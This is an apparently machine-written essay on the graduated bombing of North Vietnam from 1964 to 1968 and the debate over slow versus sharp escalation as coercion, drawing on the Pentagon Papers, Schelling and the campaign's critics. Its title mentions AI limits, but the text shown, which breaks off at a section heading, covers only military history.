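# Slow escalation as a way to coerce: the critique from the Vietnam air war onward, and what it means for small breaches of AI limits

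## Graduated pressure on North Vietnam: the plan and the bombing, 1964–1968

A government that uses force or threats to coerce an adversary has to choose how fast to raise the pressure. It can escalate in small steps, waiting after each to see whether the adversary reconsiders, or do most of what it can at the start. Debate about that choice still goes back to the American bombing of North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968, which President Lyndon Johnson's administration deliberately escalated slowly without achieving its aims.

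Coercion means using threats or limited force to make an opponent choose to comply, rather than taking what one wants by force. For example, an air force is coercing if it destroys some of the trucks on a supply road and threatens to destroy more unless the traffic stops. If it destroys every truck, it has closed the road by force. Deterrence is coercion meant to keep an opponent from starting something, and compellence is coercion meant to make an opponent stop or undo something already under way. The bombing, code-named Rolling Thunder, was mainly compellence, since North Vietnam was already sending men and supplies to the insurgents in South Vietnam.

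Gradualism, or graduated escalation, means raising pressure in small steps, with a chance to comply after each. Sharp escalation means applying most of the available pressure early and at once. The Johnson administration called its gradualist policy graduated pressure. Coercion is also usually divided into punishment, which works by inflicting pain, and denial, which works by making the opponent's plan fail. A government can do either one quickly or slowly. Rolling Thunder mixed the two and changed the mixture as it went, which is one reason people still disagree about what it tested.

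### The choice of late 1964

By the autumn of 1964 South Vietnam's government, an American ally, was losing its war against the Viet Cong, communist-led insurgents whom North Vietnam supported. On 1 November the Viet Cong mortared the American airbase at Bien Hoa, killing four Americans and destroying five bombers. President Johnson, two days from an election, did not retaliate. He appointed a working group under William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, to propose alternatives. *Military Pressures Against NVN*, a volume of the Pentagon Papers, the classified Defense Department history leaked in 1971, gives the fullest account of what followed.

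The group drew up three options. Option A continued what the United States was already doing, with prompt reprisals for attacks on American forces. Option B, which officials nicknamed the "fast/full squeeze", was a bombing campaign that would escalate rapidly and without interruption until North Vietnam stopped supporting the insurgency, perhaps with an early attack on the airfield at Phuc Yen. Under Option C, the slow version, American aircraft would strike infiltration routes in Laos, then routes inside North Vietnam, then other targets there, while Washington declared itself willing to negotiate. After any step, the President could go on, hold or speed up.

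During November the three options became more alike. Option A gained some low-level strikes and Option C a tougher negotiating position, so by the end of the month all three included pressure on the North and terms that ruled out early talks. The Pentagon's historians suspected that some members of the group made Option B harsh to discourage their superiors from choosing it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, said Option B did not represent their views.

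The Chiefs wanted sharp escalation. John Correll, writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2015, described their list of 94 targets, which they proposed to bomb within 20 days: 53 military installations and ports, 12 nodes on lines of communication, 12 road and rail routes, nine airfields and eight industrial sites. Their formal advice to Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, set out five possible courses and judged that two had a probability of success. One was an intense campaign meant to have a major effect from the outset. The President could suspend it if North Vietnam met American aims early, so even this plan left Hanoi a choice. The other was a graduated campaign, which the Chiefs would accept if the President decided in advance to carry it, if necessary, to the full limit of what military action could do. They objected to Option C because its pace was uncertain and because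 it included no decision to see the campaign through. A slow campaign need not have the second fault.

Most civilian officials preferred the gradual course. When the President's principal advisers met on 24 November, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, favoured Option B, possibly with support from CIA director John McCone. McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, William's brother, leaned towards some version of Option C. George Ball, the under secretary of state, doubted that any of it would help.

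Few of these men expected much from the policy they were recommending. In their first paper, the intelligence specialists wrote that the main sources of communist strength were inside South Vietnam. They found very little likelihood that bombing would break Hanoi's will, since the leaders there believed they could outlast the United States. The working group softened that text after the Chiefs' representative objected. The group thought Option B probably had a better chance than the others of achieving American aims, but recommended C because it seemed easier to control and less likely to end in a major war. The principal advisers, except Wheeler, then doubted that B had the better chance. The group's best case for C was that Hanoi might pretend to comply and wait for another opportunity. By January 1965 William Bundy still supported the strikes but claimed only "some faint hope" that they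 would improve matters in the South. He added that they would leave the United States better placed to defend Thailand, because Asians would have seen it try.

The Pentagon's historians offered two explanations for why officials used such modest means to pursue the large aim of securing a non-communist South Vietnam. One was that some officials believed measured doses of force would bring predictable responses, and underestimated how committed Hanoi was. The other was that they had run out of other ideas. Officials' written doubts fit the second explanation somewhat better, though both could easily have been true of different people, or of the same person at different times.

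On 1 December Johnson approved a first phase of about thirty days and agreed only in principle to a second phase of gradually escalating air strikes on the North. He made the second phase conditional on reform in Saigon, but within three weeks the generals there purged the civilian government. The first phase was very mild. McNamara set its new air operations over Laos at two missions a week of four aircraft each, and the North Vietnamese apparently did not distinguish them from the Laotian air force's own strikes until well into January. On Christmas Eve the Viet Cong bombed an American officers' billet in Saigon, and the administration again did nothing, against the advice of its ambassador and commanders.

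### McGeorge Bundy's memorandum

McGeorge Bundy was finishing a visit to South Vietnam on 7 February 1965 when the Viet Cong attacked American installations at Pleiku and killed nine Americans. Johnson ordered an air raid on the North in reprisal. That night Bundy gave him a paper proposing to make such reprisals a policy. In the covering text, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, he wrote that defeat appeared inevitable without new American action, probably within the next year or so. He added that the one weakness Washington could fix was a widespread belief that it lacked the will and patience to stay the course.

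An annex, published in part as *Excerpts from McGeorge Bundy's Memo to President Johnson, February 7, 1965*, explained how the policy would work. The United States would begin by answering particular attacks. Once the programme was running, it would stop matching each raid to an incident and would publish weekly lists of Viet Cong violence to convey that it was bombing in response to the violence as a whole. The bombing would rise and fall with the level of violence in the South, rapidly and visibly, so that Hanoi could see what it would gain by stopping. The United States would apply force so that there was always "a prospect of worse to come".

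Bundy preferred a continuous campaign to one-for-one answers. If the United States bombed only after spectacular attacks, the communists could escape the bombing by giving up those attacks, which were a small part of what they were doing. Under a continuous programme, they would have to give up enough of the insurgency for the South Vietnamese government to recover the countryside. His immediate aim was to influence the state of mind of people in the South, both the government's supporters and the Viet Cong's cadres. Changing Hanoi's will was an important but longer-range aim.

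Bundy wrote that the odds of success were impossible to estimate with any accuracy and might lie between 25% and 75%, a range so wide that it is hardly a forecast. He thought the policy worth adopting even if it failed, because it would blunt the charge that the United States had not done all it could, and because it would make guerrilla war more punishing for anyone who tried it later. A few lines later he conceded that failure in Vietnam, for any reason, would gravely weaken America's ability to deter such wars, which weakens his second reason.

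The plan depended on tying the bombing to Viet Cong violence, but that link began to weaken within days. On 10 February the Viet Cong blew up an American billet at Qui Nhon and killed 23 men. The White House attributed the raid that followed to "continued acts of aggression" in general. *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, another volume of the Pentagon Papers, describes this wording as a deliberate choice, meant to widen reprisal as imperceptibly as possible into a campaign whose rate and scale the United States would set. Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon, backed Bundy's proposal but saw its real benefit in coercing the North. Admiral U. S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, wanted Washington to replace the word "reprisals" with "pressures". The men who agreed to bomb thus had different purposes in mind. A Defense Department study records that McNamara gave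 the campaign three purposes, which were to raise South Vietnamese morale, to reduce infiltration into the South and make it harder, and to force the communists at some point to negotiate.

### The campaign, 1965–1968

Johnson approved "measured and limited air action" on 13 February. He set the first strike for the 20th, but a coup attempt in Saigon, a British and Soviet diplomatic initiative and then bad weather delayed it until 2 March, and the first strike flown was Rolling Thunder V. That day 104 American aircraft attacked an ammunition depot at Xom Bang, 35 miles inside North Vietnam, while 19 South Vietnamese aircraft hit a naval base. The attackers lost six aircraft. The Air Force Historical Support Division's *1965* fact sheet gives 24 February as the start date.

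No more raids followed for twelve days. Taylor, who had argued for a measured campaign, complained to Washington on 8 March that the long gap, the light attacks and the fuss over diplomatic feelers were weakening the signal. He wanted a programme of several weeks, with strikes moving steadily north. After a second attack on 14 and 15 March, Johnson accepted much of this advice, and from 19 March the raids became regular.

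Washington controlled the air strikes closely. In the early weeks, Correll reports, the air commander in Saigon received orders specifying how many aircraft to send, how many bombs each would carry and when they would arrive. Later in March commanders could choose when to strike within a one-week period, and eventually Washington approved targets two weeks at a time. At the end of the month the Joint Chiefs submitted a twelve-week plan and recommended adopting only its first phase, but neither McNamara nor Johnson would approve strikes several weeks in advance. Officials made many of the final target choices at Tuesday lunches in the White House, which, according to Sharp, no professional military officer attended until late 1967.

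The first real review came on 1 and 2 April, when Washington saw no sign of Hanoi giving way. McGeorge Bundy signed the resulting order, *National Security Action Memorandum Number 328*, on 6 April 1965. It kept the bombing at "roughly the present slowly ascending tempo" and put off any mining of North Vietnam's ports pending further study. It preserved a trace of his February idea, since the United States was to add strikes if the Viet Cong did more and might slow down if they did less, which the order called unlikely. It also gave American Marines in the South a more active role, which in practice opened the ground war, and called for all these changes to appear gradual and consistent with existing policy. McCone dissented because he thought sending troops into combat made sense only if the air strikes were heavy enough to hurt.

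The slow escalation stopped on 20 April, seven weeks after the first strike, when McNamara, Taylor and the senior commanders met in Honolulu. They agreed to hold the raids at about their existing level, on a "plateau", and to put the greater effort into the South. They reasoned that repeating the raids would supply enough pressure. They also wanted to avoid "killing the hostage", which meant destroying the valuable targets in the "Hanoi do-not", the area around the city that pilots were not allowed to attack. A threat to destroy something loses its force once the thing is gone. They planned to break the enemy's will by denying him victory, and within days McNamara was telling the press, with maps and charts, that the purpose of the bombing was interdiction, the cutting of supply routes. In the terms set out above, the campaign had moved from punishment towards denial, which depended chiefly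 on the ground fighting in the South.

On 13 May Johnson suspended the raids, without public announcement, to test Hanoi's reaction. Rusk explained the pause to the Soviet ambassador and repeated that there could be peace only if North Vietnam stopped attacking the South. In Moscow the North Vietnamese ambassador refused to receive the American message, and his embassy returned a written copy, ostensibly unopened. Hanoi denounced the pause as a trick, and the bombing resumed on 18 May. A few hours later a North Vietnamese official in Paris seemed to hint at softer terms, but attempts to clarify the hint failed. The Pentagon's historians concluded that the pause had looked more like preparation for heavier bombing than an attempt to draw out a concession. That judgement seems fair, since the pause lasted five days and the accompanying note was stiff. The pause gave Hanoi a chance to comply,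 as gradualism prescribes, but little time to do so.

By June Rolling Thunder had grown to ten or twelve missions a week and had struck 24 of the Joint Chiefs' 94 targets. The Chiefs had wanted to strike all 94 within three weeks. Over the next three years Johnson approved more targets and let the raids go farther north, but he kept them restricted, partly because he feared that China or the Soviet Union would intervene. He put the most important targets off limits. The Air Force historian Wayne Thompson, whom Correll quotes, notes that government buildings in central Hanoi were never on the list. Johnson ordered six more bombing halts after the one in May 1965, and Hanoi ignored those too.

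In 1968 newspapers reported that General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, had asked for 207,000 more troops in addition to the half million he already had. In March Johnson stopped part of the bombing and decided not to seek another term. The North Vietnamese then agreed to talk, and the bombing of the North stopped completely on 1 November.

### Scale and result

Although the campaign escalated slowly, it became very large. The Naval History and Heritage Command counts 152,399 attack sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) by the Navy and Marine Corps and 153,784 by the Air Force, which dropped 864,000 tons of bombs and missiles on North Vietnam. By comparison, American aircraft dropped 653,000 tons of conventional bombs in the three years of the Korean War. According to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Operation ROLLING THUNDER Begins the Sustained Bombing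 of North Vietnam*, the United States lost almost 1,000 aircraft during Rolling Thunder, and nearly as many airmen were killed, missing or captured. The Commemoration estimates that many tens of thousands of Vietnamese died, most of them civilians, though the precise number remains in dispute.

Nearly all historians agree that Hanoi did not yield and that the bombing did not reduce the flow of men and supplies to the South enough to matter. Even people who blame each other for the failure agree on this. Correll, who defends the airmen and faults the civilians' strategy, accepts that Rolling Thunder did not achieve its objectives. The Pentagon's analysts, who thought little of air power, had written much the same by 1968.

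The bombing did best at the first of McNamara's three purposes, raising morale in the South, which in Saigon's view had improved by the end of March 1965, at least temporarily. It did less to reduce infiltration. Even Sharp, among the strongest advocates of heavier bombing, held that air attacks on supply routes could hinder the traffic but never stop it, and China and the Soviet Union replaced what the bombs destroyed. The third purpose was to bring Hanoi to negotiate, but according to the Pentagon history, the early raids seemed to stiffen its position. North Vietnamese diplomats did meet the Americans in Paris in 1968, after Johnson had begun to cut back the bombing, and a settlement took nearly four more years of war.

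## The case against slow escalation: it shows weak resolve and gives time to adapt

CIA director John McCone explained his dissent more fully in his *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence McCone to President Johnson* of 28 April 1965. He wrote that by striking only bridges, military installations and supply routes, the United States was in effect telling the communists that fear of a wider war limited its determination to win. He thought they would probably decide they could accept a good deal of bomb damage while they improved their air defences and stepped up the insurgency in the South. If that lasted several months, he expected world opinion to turn against the United States and support at home to erode.

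Later critics have added evidence, but most make one or more of McCone's three arguments: slow escalation shows weak resolve, gives the target time to adapt, and gives opponents of the campaign time to organise. McCone asked Johnson to hit North Vietnam's fuel, electric power and air defences, including the missile sites then under construction, but ruled out bombing population centres. He wanted to "tighten the tourniquet" until Hanoi weighed its losses against its prospects in the South and looked for a political way out.

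### Faster, heavier or wider

McCone objected to the choice of targets more than to the speed. Johnson asked McCone's successor, William Raborn, to comment on the letter, and Raborn understood McCone to mean that the heavier attacks "need not be sudden and dramatic". *Letter From Director of Central Intelligence Raborn to President Johnson*, written in early May, recommends starting the larger programme promptly, since the communists might be "slow to get the message" if the attacks increased too gradually. But much of Raborn's advice was consistent with graduated pressure. He wanted an irregular pace, with intervals in which Hanoi could move towards talks without losing face, and he thought it better to begin just after a major Viet Cong attack than just before one.

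The military critics also disagreed among themselves. Admiral Sharp and Ambassador Taylor, a retired general, wanted faster steps. General John McConnell, the Air Force chief of staff, wanted to destroy all 94 targets on the Joint Chiefs' list in 28 days. Strikes would have started in the southern part of North Vietnam and continued every two to six days until they reached Hanoi. He withdrew the proposal when he saw that the other Chiefs preferred a longer plan focused on cutting supply routes.

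The twelve-week plan that the Chiefs sent McNamara in March 1965, which *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* reproduces, was surprisingly gradual. American aircraft would spend three weeks attacking roads and railways south of the 20th parallel, then attack radars farther north and the land routes from China. They would mine the approaches to the ports in the ninth week and hit ammunition and supply dumps in the tenth. In the last two weeks they would strike industry outside populated areas, so that North Vietnam's leaders would realise that Hanoi and the main port, Haiphong, came next. The planners expected to fly about 300 strike sorties a week, though Sharp had reported that he could sustain about 1,600. The plan would have raised pressure in steps and ended with a threat, but its steps were much larger than Johnson's and followed a timetable.

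In January 1966, during a long bombing halt, the Joint Chiefs called for a "sharp blow" followed by uninterrupted, increasing pressure, and for the immediate mining of the ports, according to a chronology in the Pentagon Papers. Sharp wanted to resume bombing at substantially higher levels at once. A year later he was again asking Washington for a wider list of targets. In August 1967 a Senate subcommittee under John Stennis heard Sharp, the Joint Chiefs and McNamara, and its members sided with the officers.

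The disagreement about schedules reflected a disagreement about purpose. McCone wanted to coerce Hanoi into choosing negotiation. The Chiefs believed that affecting Hanoi's will required hitting hard at its capabilities, and many later critics drop the question of will almost entirely. Parks, in *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War*, complained that Johnson had turned a campaign against supplies into a set of diplomatic signals and had ignored such principles of war as mass and surprise. For such critics, "faster" often meant "against more important targets", but a government can attack important targets at any speed. Some blame the pace of Rolling Thunder, and others blame the list of things American aircraft were forbidden to hit. The campaign was both slow and restricted, so its failure alone cannot show which critics are right. Huggins, an Air Force officer, asked in his thesis *Airpower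 and Gradual Escalation* (2000) whether factors unrelated to gradualism had doomed Rolling Thunder. He noted that most officers were unwilling even to consider the idea.

### How small steps can show weak resolve

Resolve is how much cost and risk a side will accept to get its way. A target cannot observe the coercer's resolve, so it has to infer it from what the coercer does. In the spring of 1965 the North Vietnamese knew roughly what American air power could do. They saw it hitting depots, barracks and bridges in the southern part of their country while leaving the Hanoi area alone, and they had to work out why the United States was using less force than it could.

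The small raids had two possible explanations. The Americans might have been holding the worst in reserve as a threat, as McGeorge Bundy intended, or they might have been afraid of what heavier bombing would bring. A government determined to see the campaign through might begin with small raids, but so might one that meant to stop if the consequences got worse, so the target learns little from them about which government it faces. An irresolute government would be much less likely to begin with a heavy attack that risked war with China, so the target would learn more from an attack of that kind.

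A coercer's later actions can make its restraint look like weak resolve. If valuable targets stay off limits month after month, it becomes harder to believe that the coercer is saving them for the next step. If it stops bombing without getting anything in return, the target may conclude that it needed the rest. Parks adds that Washington made clear, in public statements and by its choice of weapons, that it would not invade North Vietnam or destroy the government in Hanoi. Raborn thought that by May 1965 the North Vietnamese had probably worked out the restrictions and would read them as a desire to play for time.

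A target that expects the coercer to stop early has a reason to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrestricted bombing would do Hanoi 100 units of harm and giving up the war in the South would do it 40. If Hanoi thinks the chance of unrestricted bombing is one in two, the expected harm from holding out is 50, and it should give way. If it thinks the chance is one in five, the expected harm is 20, and it should hold out. Each pause or spared target that lowers Hanoi's estimate of that chance weakens the threat, even though American aircraft could still do the same damage.

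In his memoir, General William Westmoreland asked how anyone could have expected Hanoi to negotiate when the Americans bombed in a manner that conveyed "not determination and resolution but weakness and trepidation" (quoted in Kort (2017), *The Americanization of the Vietnam War, 1963–1968*). The historian Michael Kort, who sympathizes with the critics, counts sixteen bombing halts, including the minor ones, and argues that they strengthened Hanoi's resolve.

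Officials in Washington had seen the danger of appearing irresolute. On 24 March 1965 John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, listed eleven events that carried a substantial risk of escalation, among them an attack on the airfield at Phuc Yen. To keep the war from growing too much or too fast, he suggested slowing the raids down, holding them level below the Phuc Yen threshold (an option he called a "circuit breaker"), or diverting the effort into a blockade or troop deployments. He added that the programme should appear relentless and that the possibility of using circuit breakers should stay secret. Within a month the Honolulu conference had levelled off the raids, and the North Vietnamese could see this by counting them.

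McCone, Raborn and Westmoreland were all inferring what Hanoi thought, and Sharp, one of the most forceful critics, drew a different inference. In August 1965 he wrote in *Telegram From the Commander in Chief, Pacific (Sharp) to the Joint Chiefs* that both the scale of the American build-up in the South and the air campaign itself had surprised Hanoi. He thought that after the first attacks the North Vietnamese had probably expected world opinion to hold the Americans to sporadic raids, if not to stop them. If so, the bombing, though limited, had gone further than Hanoi expected. Sharp worried more about what had happened since, writing that the communists were now taking comfort from their improved air defences.

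### How a target uses the time

Adaptation is whatever a target does to make later steps hurt less. A light first raid does little damage and shows the target what the attacker wants to hit. The target can then move or hide those things, build spares, evacuate people, post guns around whatever it cannot move, and ask its allies to replace what it loses. By the next step, each bomb destroys less and the attacker loses more aircraft on each raid. If the target adapts quickly enough, the attacker has to escalate just to keep the pressure where it was.

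General Wheeler predicted before the campaign began that gradual bombing would give North Vietnam time to adapt. In February 1965 the Chiefs showed McNamara that five bridges and one rail yard were the vulnerable points on the southern part of North Vietnam's railway. Wheeler wanted to strike all six at once, which would take at least 201 sorties. He warned that if the Americans began with the southernmost targets, the North Vietnamese would protect their bridges and rolling stock and start work on train ferries and truck by-passes. If politics ruled out a single attack, he wanted to hit the two northern bridges first to trap as many trains as possible south of them. McNamara asked for a plan but also wanted the option of attacking the targets one at a time.

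Parks describes the kind of adaptation Wheeler had warned of, on a much larger scale. By his account, the North Vietnamese organised more than 500,000 civilians to repair roads and railways and move supplies, and another 250,000 to man air defences. They dispersed military stores and imported 2,000 generators to offset the loss of power stations. He reproduces an aerial photograph of a bridge whose main span American fighters had brought down. North Vietnamese engineers had bulldozed two dry fords beside it and built an underwater ford downstream.

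Fuel is perhaps the clearest case. McCone asked Johnson to attack it in April 1965. In August Sharp proposed striking the stores at Hanoi and Haiphong, partly because much of the population of the Red River delta would see the fires. American aircraft bombed a petroleum storage area near Hanoi on 29 June 1966, fourteen months after McCone's request. The delay had given the North Vietnamese time to disperse their oil. According to Kort, the bombing eventually destroyed 65% of the country's fuel storage capacity, but trucks and boats kept carrying supplies south.

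General William Momyer, who commanded the Seventh Air Force in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968, argued that an air force should attack supplies while they are still in bulk, at factories, refineries and rail yards, because it cannot completely cut off an enemy who will accept any losses to move them. Once the enemy has dispersed them among thousands of trucks, sampans and bicycles, he argued, the attacker is sending expensive aircraft after cheap vehicles. By Parks's count, American aircraft flew 106,000 sorties over North Vietnam in 1966, but only about 1,000 were against the 22 fixed targets that the White House had authorised.

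The slow pace of escalation does not account for all of this. About a third of North Vietnam's imports came by rail from China, and most of the rest came through the port of Haiphong, which Johnson refused to mine because Soviet ships used it. That refusal, rather than time to adapt, protected Haiphong's shipping. The case against slow escalation is stronger for targets that American aircraft did attack, but late, such as the fuel stores and air defences.

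### The air defences and the missile sites

North Vietnam's air defences grew as the bombing increased. The table gives Kort's figures, except for the number of missile sites in 1965, which comes from Parks.

| | Late 1964 | End of 1965 | November 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aircraft guns | 1,400 | more than 2,200 | more than 8,000 |
| Missile sites | none in use | more than 60 identified around Hanoi and Haiphong | 200 |
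| Radars | no figure | no figure | more than 400 |
| Fighter aircraft | 34, all older types | no figure | 75, some of them advanced MiG-21s |

Kort also writes that the North Vietnamese had placed almost 1,000 guns at likely targets by February 1965, so the figure for the end of that year may leave out guns elsewhere, but the trend is clear. Guns accounted for 68% of the American aircraft lost in the whole war. Missiles brought down relatively few, but pilots often dived to escape them, which took them into range of the guns.

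In early April 1965, American intelligence discovered that the North Vietnamese were building sites for Soviet SA-2 missiles. Westmoreland and his air commander, General Joseph Moore, wanted to bomb the sites before crews could finish them. According to Westmoreland's memoir, when they raised this with McNaughton in Saigon, he told them the missiles were "just a political ploy by the Russians to appease Hanoi". McNaughton had also written to McNamara that leaving the sites alone would signal to North Vietnam not to use the missiles, and McNamara agreed.

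On 24 July a missile brought down an American aircraft for the first time. Johnson then allowed attacks on missile sites, but only on those firing at American aircraft and outside the Hanoi and Haiphong area. The North Vietnamese put as many sites as they could within ten miles of Hanoi, where American pilots normally could not attack. From there the missiles could reach aircraft up to 27 miles from the city, close to most of the important targets on the transport routes. Navy pilots once found 111 missiles on railway wagons and were not allowed to attack them. "We had to fight all 111 one at a time," one pilot said. Johnson and McNamara also kept American aircraft away from the North Vietnamese fighter bases for two years, and did not authorise an attack on the one at Phuc Yen until 24 October 1967.

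The missile episode is the critics' best evidence, because American officials tried to signal restraint and the North Vietnamese used the time to arm. Leslie Gelb and Richard Betts, historians who do not share the critics' general view of the war, accept that McNaughton was wrong about the missiles. Momyer went further, arguing that the whole system was still new in early 1965 and that American aircraft could have destroyed it without significant losses.

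McNaughton had another reason for caution, which Westmoreland's story leaves out. In March he had listed the first attack on missiles with Soviet or Chinese crews among the dangerous events. Bombing the sites might have killed Russians, and the Soviet Union could have sent more missiles. Momyer may be right that the Americans could have attacked early with few losses, but this would only have delayed the defences unless they had also stopped the imports.

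### How time helps the opposition

A slow campaign gives opposition more time to grow, which can weaken the coercer's resolve as well as its reputation for resolve. People see reports of dead civilians and lost pilots, opponents at home and abroad organise, and allies grow uneasy. The coercer's leaders then find it harder to carry out the next step, and the target, which follows the news, takes their next threat less seriously.

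Raborn expected pressure to stop the bombing to grow with every day and week, from the American public, the press, the United Nations and opinion abroad. He wrote that the communists knew this and were counting on it. Parks thought gradualism did its greatest harm in American politics, since Johnson was asking the public for patience, "the one virtue it lacks". His account of American character is a caricature, but he also claims, more specifically, that governments traditionally friendly to the United States withdrew their support as the campaign dragged on.

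The events of 1965 support only part of this argument. Opposition to the bombing did grow, and mounting pressure for a halt in April and early May helped produce the pause of 13 May. But opposition also grew very fast. Fifteen non-aligned governments met in Belgrade on 13 March, eleven days after the first raid, and issued an appeal for negotiations that seventeen eventually signed. They were reacting to a few light attacks, and a 28-day assault on 94 targets would surely have provoked a stronger reaction. Raborn, who wanted heavier bombing, asked the administration to manage it so that it would not "suddenly produce extreme world pressures" against the United States. A critic who prefers a short, heavy campaign on these grounds has to believe that it would have ended before the outcry could stop it.

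### McMaster on why the pace was slow

H. R. McMaster, an army officer and historian, shifted the argument from the bombing to the men who ordered it. In *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), as Kort summarises it, McMaster argued that Johnson's domestic aims dictated his policy in Vietnam. Johnson wanted first to win the 1964 election as the moderate candidate and then to protect his programme of social reform, so he would commit only enough force to keep the Saigon government from losing. McNamara had little respect for professional officers. Helped by Taylor, who chaired the Joint Chiefs until 1964, he kept the other Chiefs' views from reaching the president. They had written to McNamara as early as January 1964 that graduated pressure could not succeed.

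McMaster also blames the Chiefs, who could not settle their interservice quarrels and went along with graduated pressure, hoping it would turn into the strategy they wanted. In July 1965, while Wheeler was in South Vietnam, the other Chiefs met members of the House Armed Services Committee and avoided questions about how much force the war would require. But Mark Moyar, another historian critical of Johnson, thinks the Chiefs chose the best of several poor options by working with the president while trying to influence him.

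McMaster's history both strengthens and weakens the argument about resolve. If Johnson was willing to do only enough to avoid losing, any North Vietnamese leader who saw weak resolve in the slow pace was right. But the pace was then a symptom of his limited commitment. A president with the same commitment might have ordered a heavy first attack and then been unwilling to follow it up, and Hanoi would have found that out a few months later. The Chiefs seem to have objected to the limited commitment as much as to the slow pace. In November 1964 Wheeler told McNamara that most of them thought the United States should leave Vietnam if it would not take further military action.

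### When the argument holds

The case against slow escalation depends on three conditions, one of which is that the target doubts the coercer's resolve to begin with. If the target already believes that the coercer will go to the limit and has decided to endure that, it learns nothing new from a heavy first blow. If it is sure that the coercer will eventually tire, a heavy blow may not change its mind either, because its doubt is about the coercer's patience. A target learns most from sharp escalation when it has not yet made up its mind.

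The target must also be able to adapt faster than the pressure rises. Whether it can depends on what the coercer threatens. A target can easily disperse oil in drums, trucks and ammunition in the weeks between raids, but not a deep-water port. A coercer therefore loses little by escalating slowly towards an attack on the port, provided that it does eventually attack. Slow escalation also gives the target time to build defences, which can protect everything else. The coercer can avoid part of this problem by attacking the defences first, which is roughly what McCone and Momyer wanted.

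Finally, an early heavy attack works only if it hurts the target enough to change its policy. McCone relied on an intelligence estimate of 18 February 1965, from which the State Department dissented. The other agencies judged that once a sustained campaign was damaging important economic or military assets, Hanoi would be more likely than not to "secure a respite" by some political move. This was a modest forecast, since a government can seek a respite, rebuild and continue its war. Raborn urged heavier raids but conceded that in the end the United States could win only in the villages of the South.

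Historians still disagree about whether such an attack was possible. Some argue that bombing could not cripple a farming country that imported its weapons. Others, such as Dale Walton, reply that a country that depends on imports is vulnerable if its ports are closed. Critics also cite the heavy bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in December 1972 and the later testimony of Bui Tin, a former North Vietnamese colonel, that the slow expansion of the bombing had not worried his side.

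## The case for graduated steps: they limit the risk of a spiral

Critics of Rolling Thunder see the targets that Johnson spared as wasted opportunities. Defenders of graduated steps answer that a coercer must leave some targets standing, because it cannot threaten what it has already destroyed. They also worry that the other side or its allies may hit back, and that each government may mistake the other's response for a new attack, a danger that many critics pass over.

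### Harm held in reserve

The Harvard economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known version of the first argument in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He argued that coercion depends on the power to hurt, which works only if the opponent decides to give way. Giving way cannot undo damage already done, so only the prospect of further damage can change the opponent's decision. He therefore thought the power to hurt was most successful when "held in reserve". *Coercion Theory*, an essay for military officers by the historian Tami Davis Biddle, explains this through Schelling's example of hostages, in which a kidnapper who kills the hostage has nothing left to trade.

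Suppose again, with invented numbers, that unrestricted bombing would do Hanoi 100 units of harm and giving up the war in the South would do it 40. If one attack did 70 units of harm at once, only 30 would be left to threaten, and Hanoi would lose less by holding out even if it were certain that the rest would follow. If a first raid did 10 units, 90 would be left, and Hanoi should give way if it thought the chance of suffering the rest was above about 44%.

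But as the critics argue about resolve, a heavy attack also makes the threat of further harm more believable. An attack that did 50 units of harm and left Hanoi 90% sure that the other 50 would follow if it held out would leave it expecting a further loss of 45, which is still enough. The hostage argument therefore limits how much a coercer should destroy at first, but it does not show that the first step should be tiny. It also applies only to harm that the coercer cannot reverse. If the United States had mined Haiphong, North Vietnam's losses would have grown every week, and Washington could have offered to clear the mines. Closing the port on the first day would therefore have been consistent with what Schelling wrote about hostages.

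Schelling's second reason for a measured pace was that a government that means to comply needs time to win over its own factions and officials and to find a way of complying that does not look like surrender. The political scientist Peter Viggo Jakobsen reduced Schelling's requirements for coercion to five. The two sides need some common interest, the threatened harm must outweigh what the target would lose by complying, and the target must believe the threat. The target must also trust that compliance will not bring new demands, and it must have time to comply.

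Huggins, who corresponded with Schelling while writing his thesis, notes that Schelling never defined gradualism in his writings. Huggins derived a theory of it from Schelling's description of the ideal way to compel. An ideal action does little harm if the opponent complies and great harm if the opponent does not. It stops automatically when the opponent complies, and the side that started it cannot call it off. Huggins took this to describe a graduated campaign, and the rising harm does fit. But Johnson's officials valued gradual bombing largely because they could call it off. Schelling's ideal supports pressure that rises on a schedule the coercer cannot change, whereas the White House was approving targets a week at a time.

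### Schelling and the officials who planned the bombing

Many officials in Washington reasoned much as Schelling did. According to *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins*, most of the civilians thought the prospect of greater pressure mattered at least as much as the damage the bombs did. At Honolulu, Ambassador Taylor warned against "killing the hostage". McNaughton's minutes described this as a shared view. In his report to Johnson, McNamara changed "shared" to "majority", although most of his other changes made the meeting sound more unanimous. So somebody in the room probably disagreed with Taylor.

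How much of this came from Schelling is uncertain. He and McNaughton had worked together on the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe after the Second World War. According to Sent's *Some Like it Cold* (2006), Schelling ran war games for the Pentagon in 1961 about a crisis over Berlin, with McNaughton and McGeorge Bundy among the players. He could not get a war started, or get either side to consider nuclear weapons seriously. According to a critical essay on Schelling in Military Strategy Magazine, he also advised McNaughton on the direction of the Vietnam war, and on Rolling Thunder in particular.

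The journalist Fred Kaplan made the strongest claim, writing in Slate in 2005 that Johnson and McNamara adopted Schelling's concept when they were looking in early 1964 for ways to step up military action against North Vietnam. Schelling's biographer, Robert Dodge, vigorously disputes Kaplan's account of Schelling's role, and Schelling later said that his theories had never directly influenced American policy in the Cold War. *Arms and Influence* came out a year after the bombing began, so the officials who planned the bombing could have known the book's ideas only from Schelling's earlier writing or from conversation.

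The planners also drew on sources other than Schelling. McNamara concluded from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 that a president should control any use of force from Washington and that slowly rising pressure could send messages to an adversary. In 1965 Herman Kahn, a strategist who had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded largely by the Air Force, published an escalation ladder, which is a list of responses ordered by severity. Kahn's had 44 rungs, the highest an all-out nuclear attack. He thought that leaders who could see the rungs could choose where to stop but, as Huggins points out, the adversary may not recognise the same rungs. The evidence shows that Schelling knew the planners and that they shared some of his ideas, but not that he designed the campaign.

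### Jervis on how frightened governments escalate

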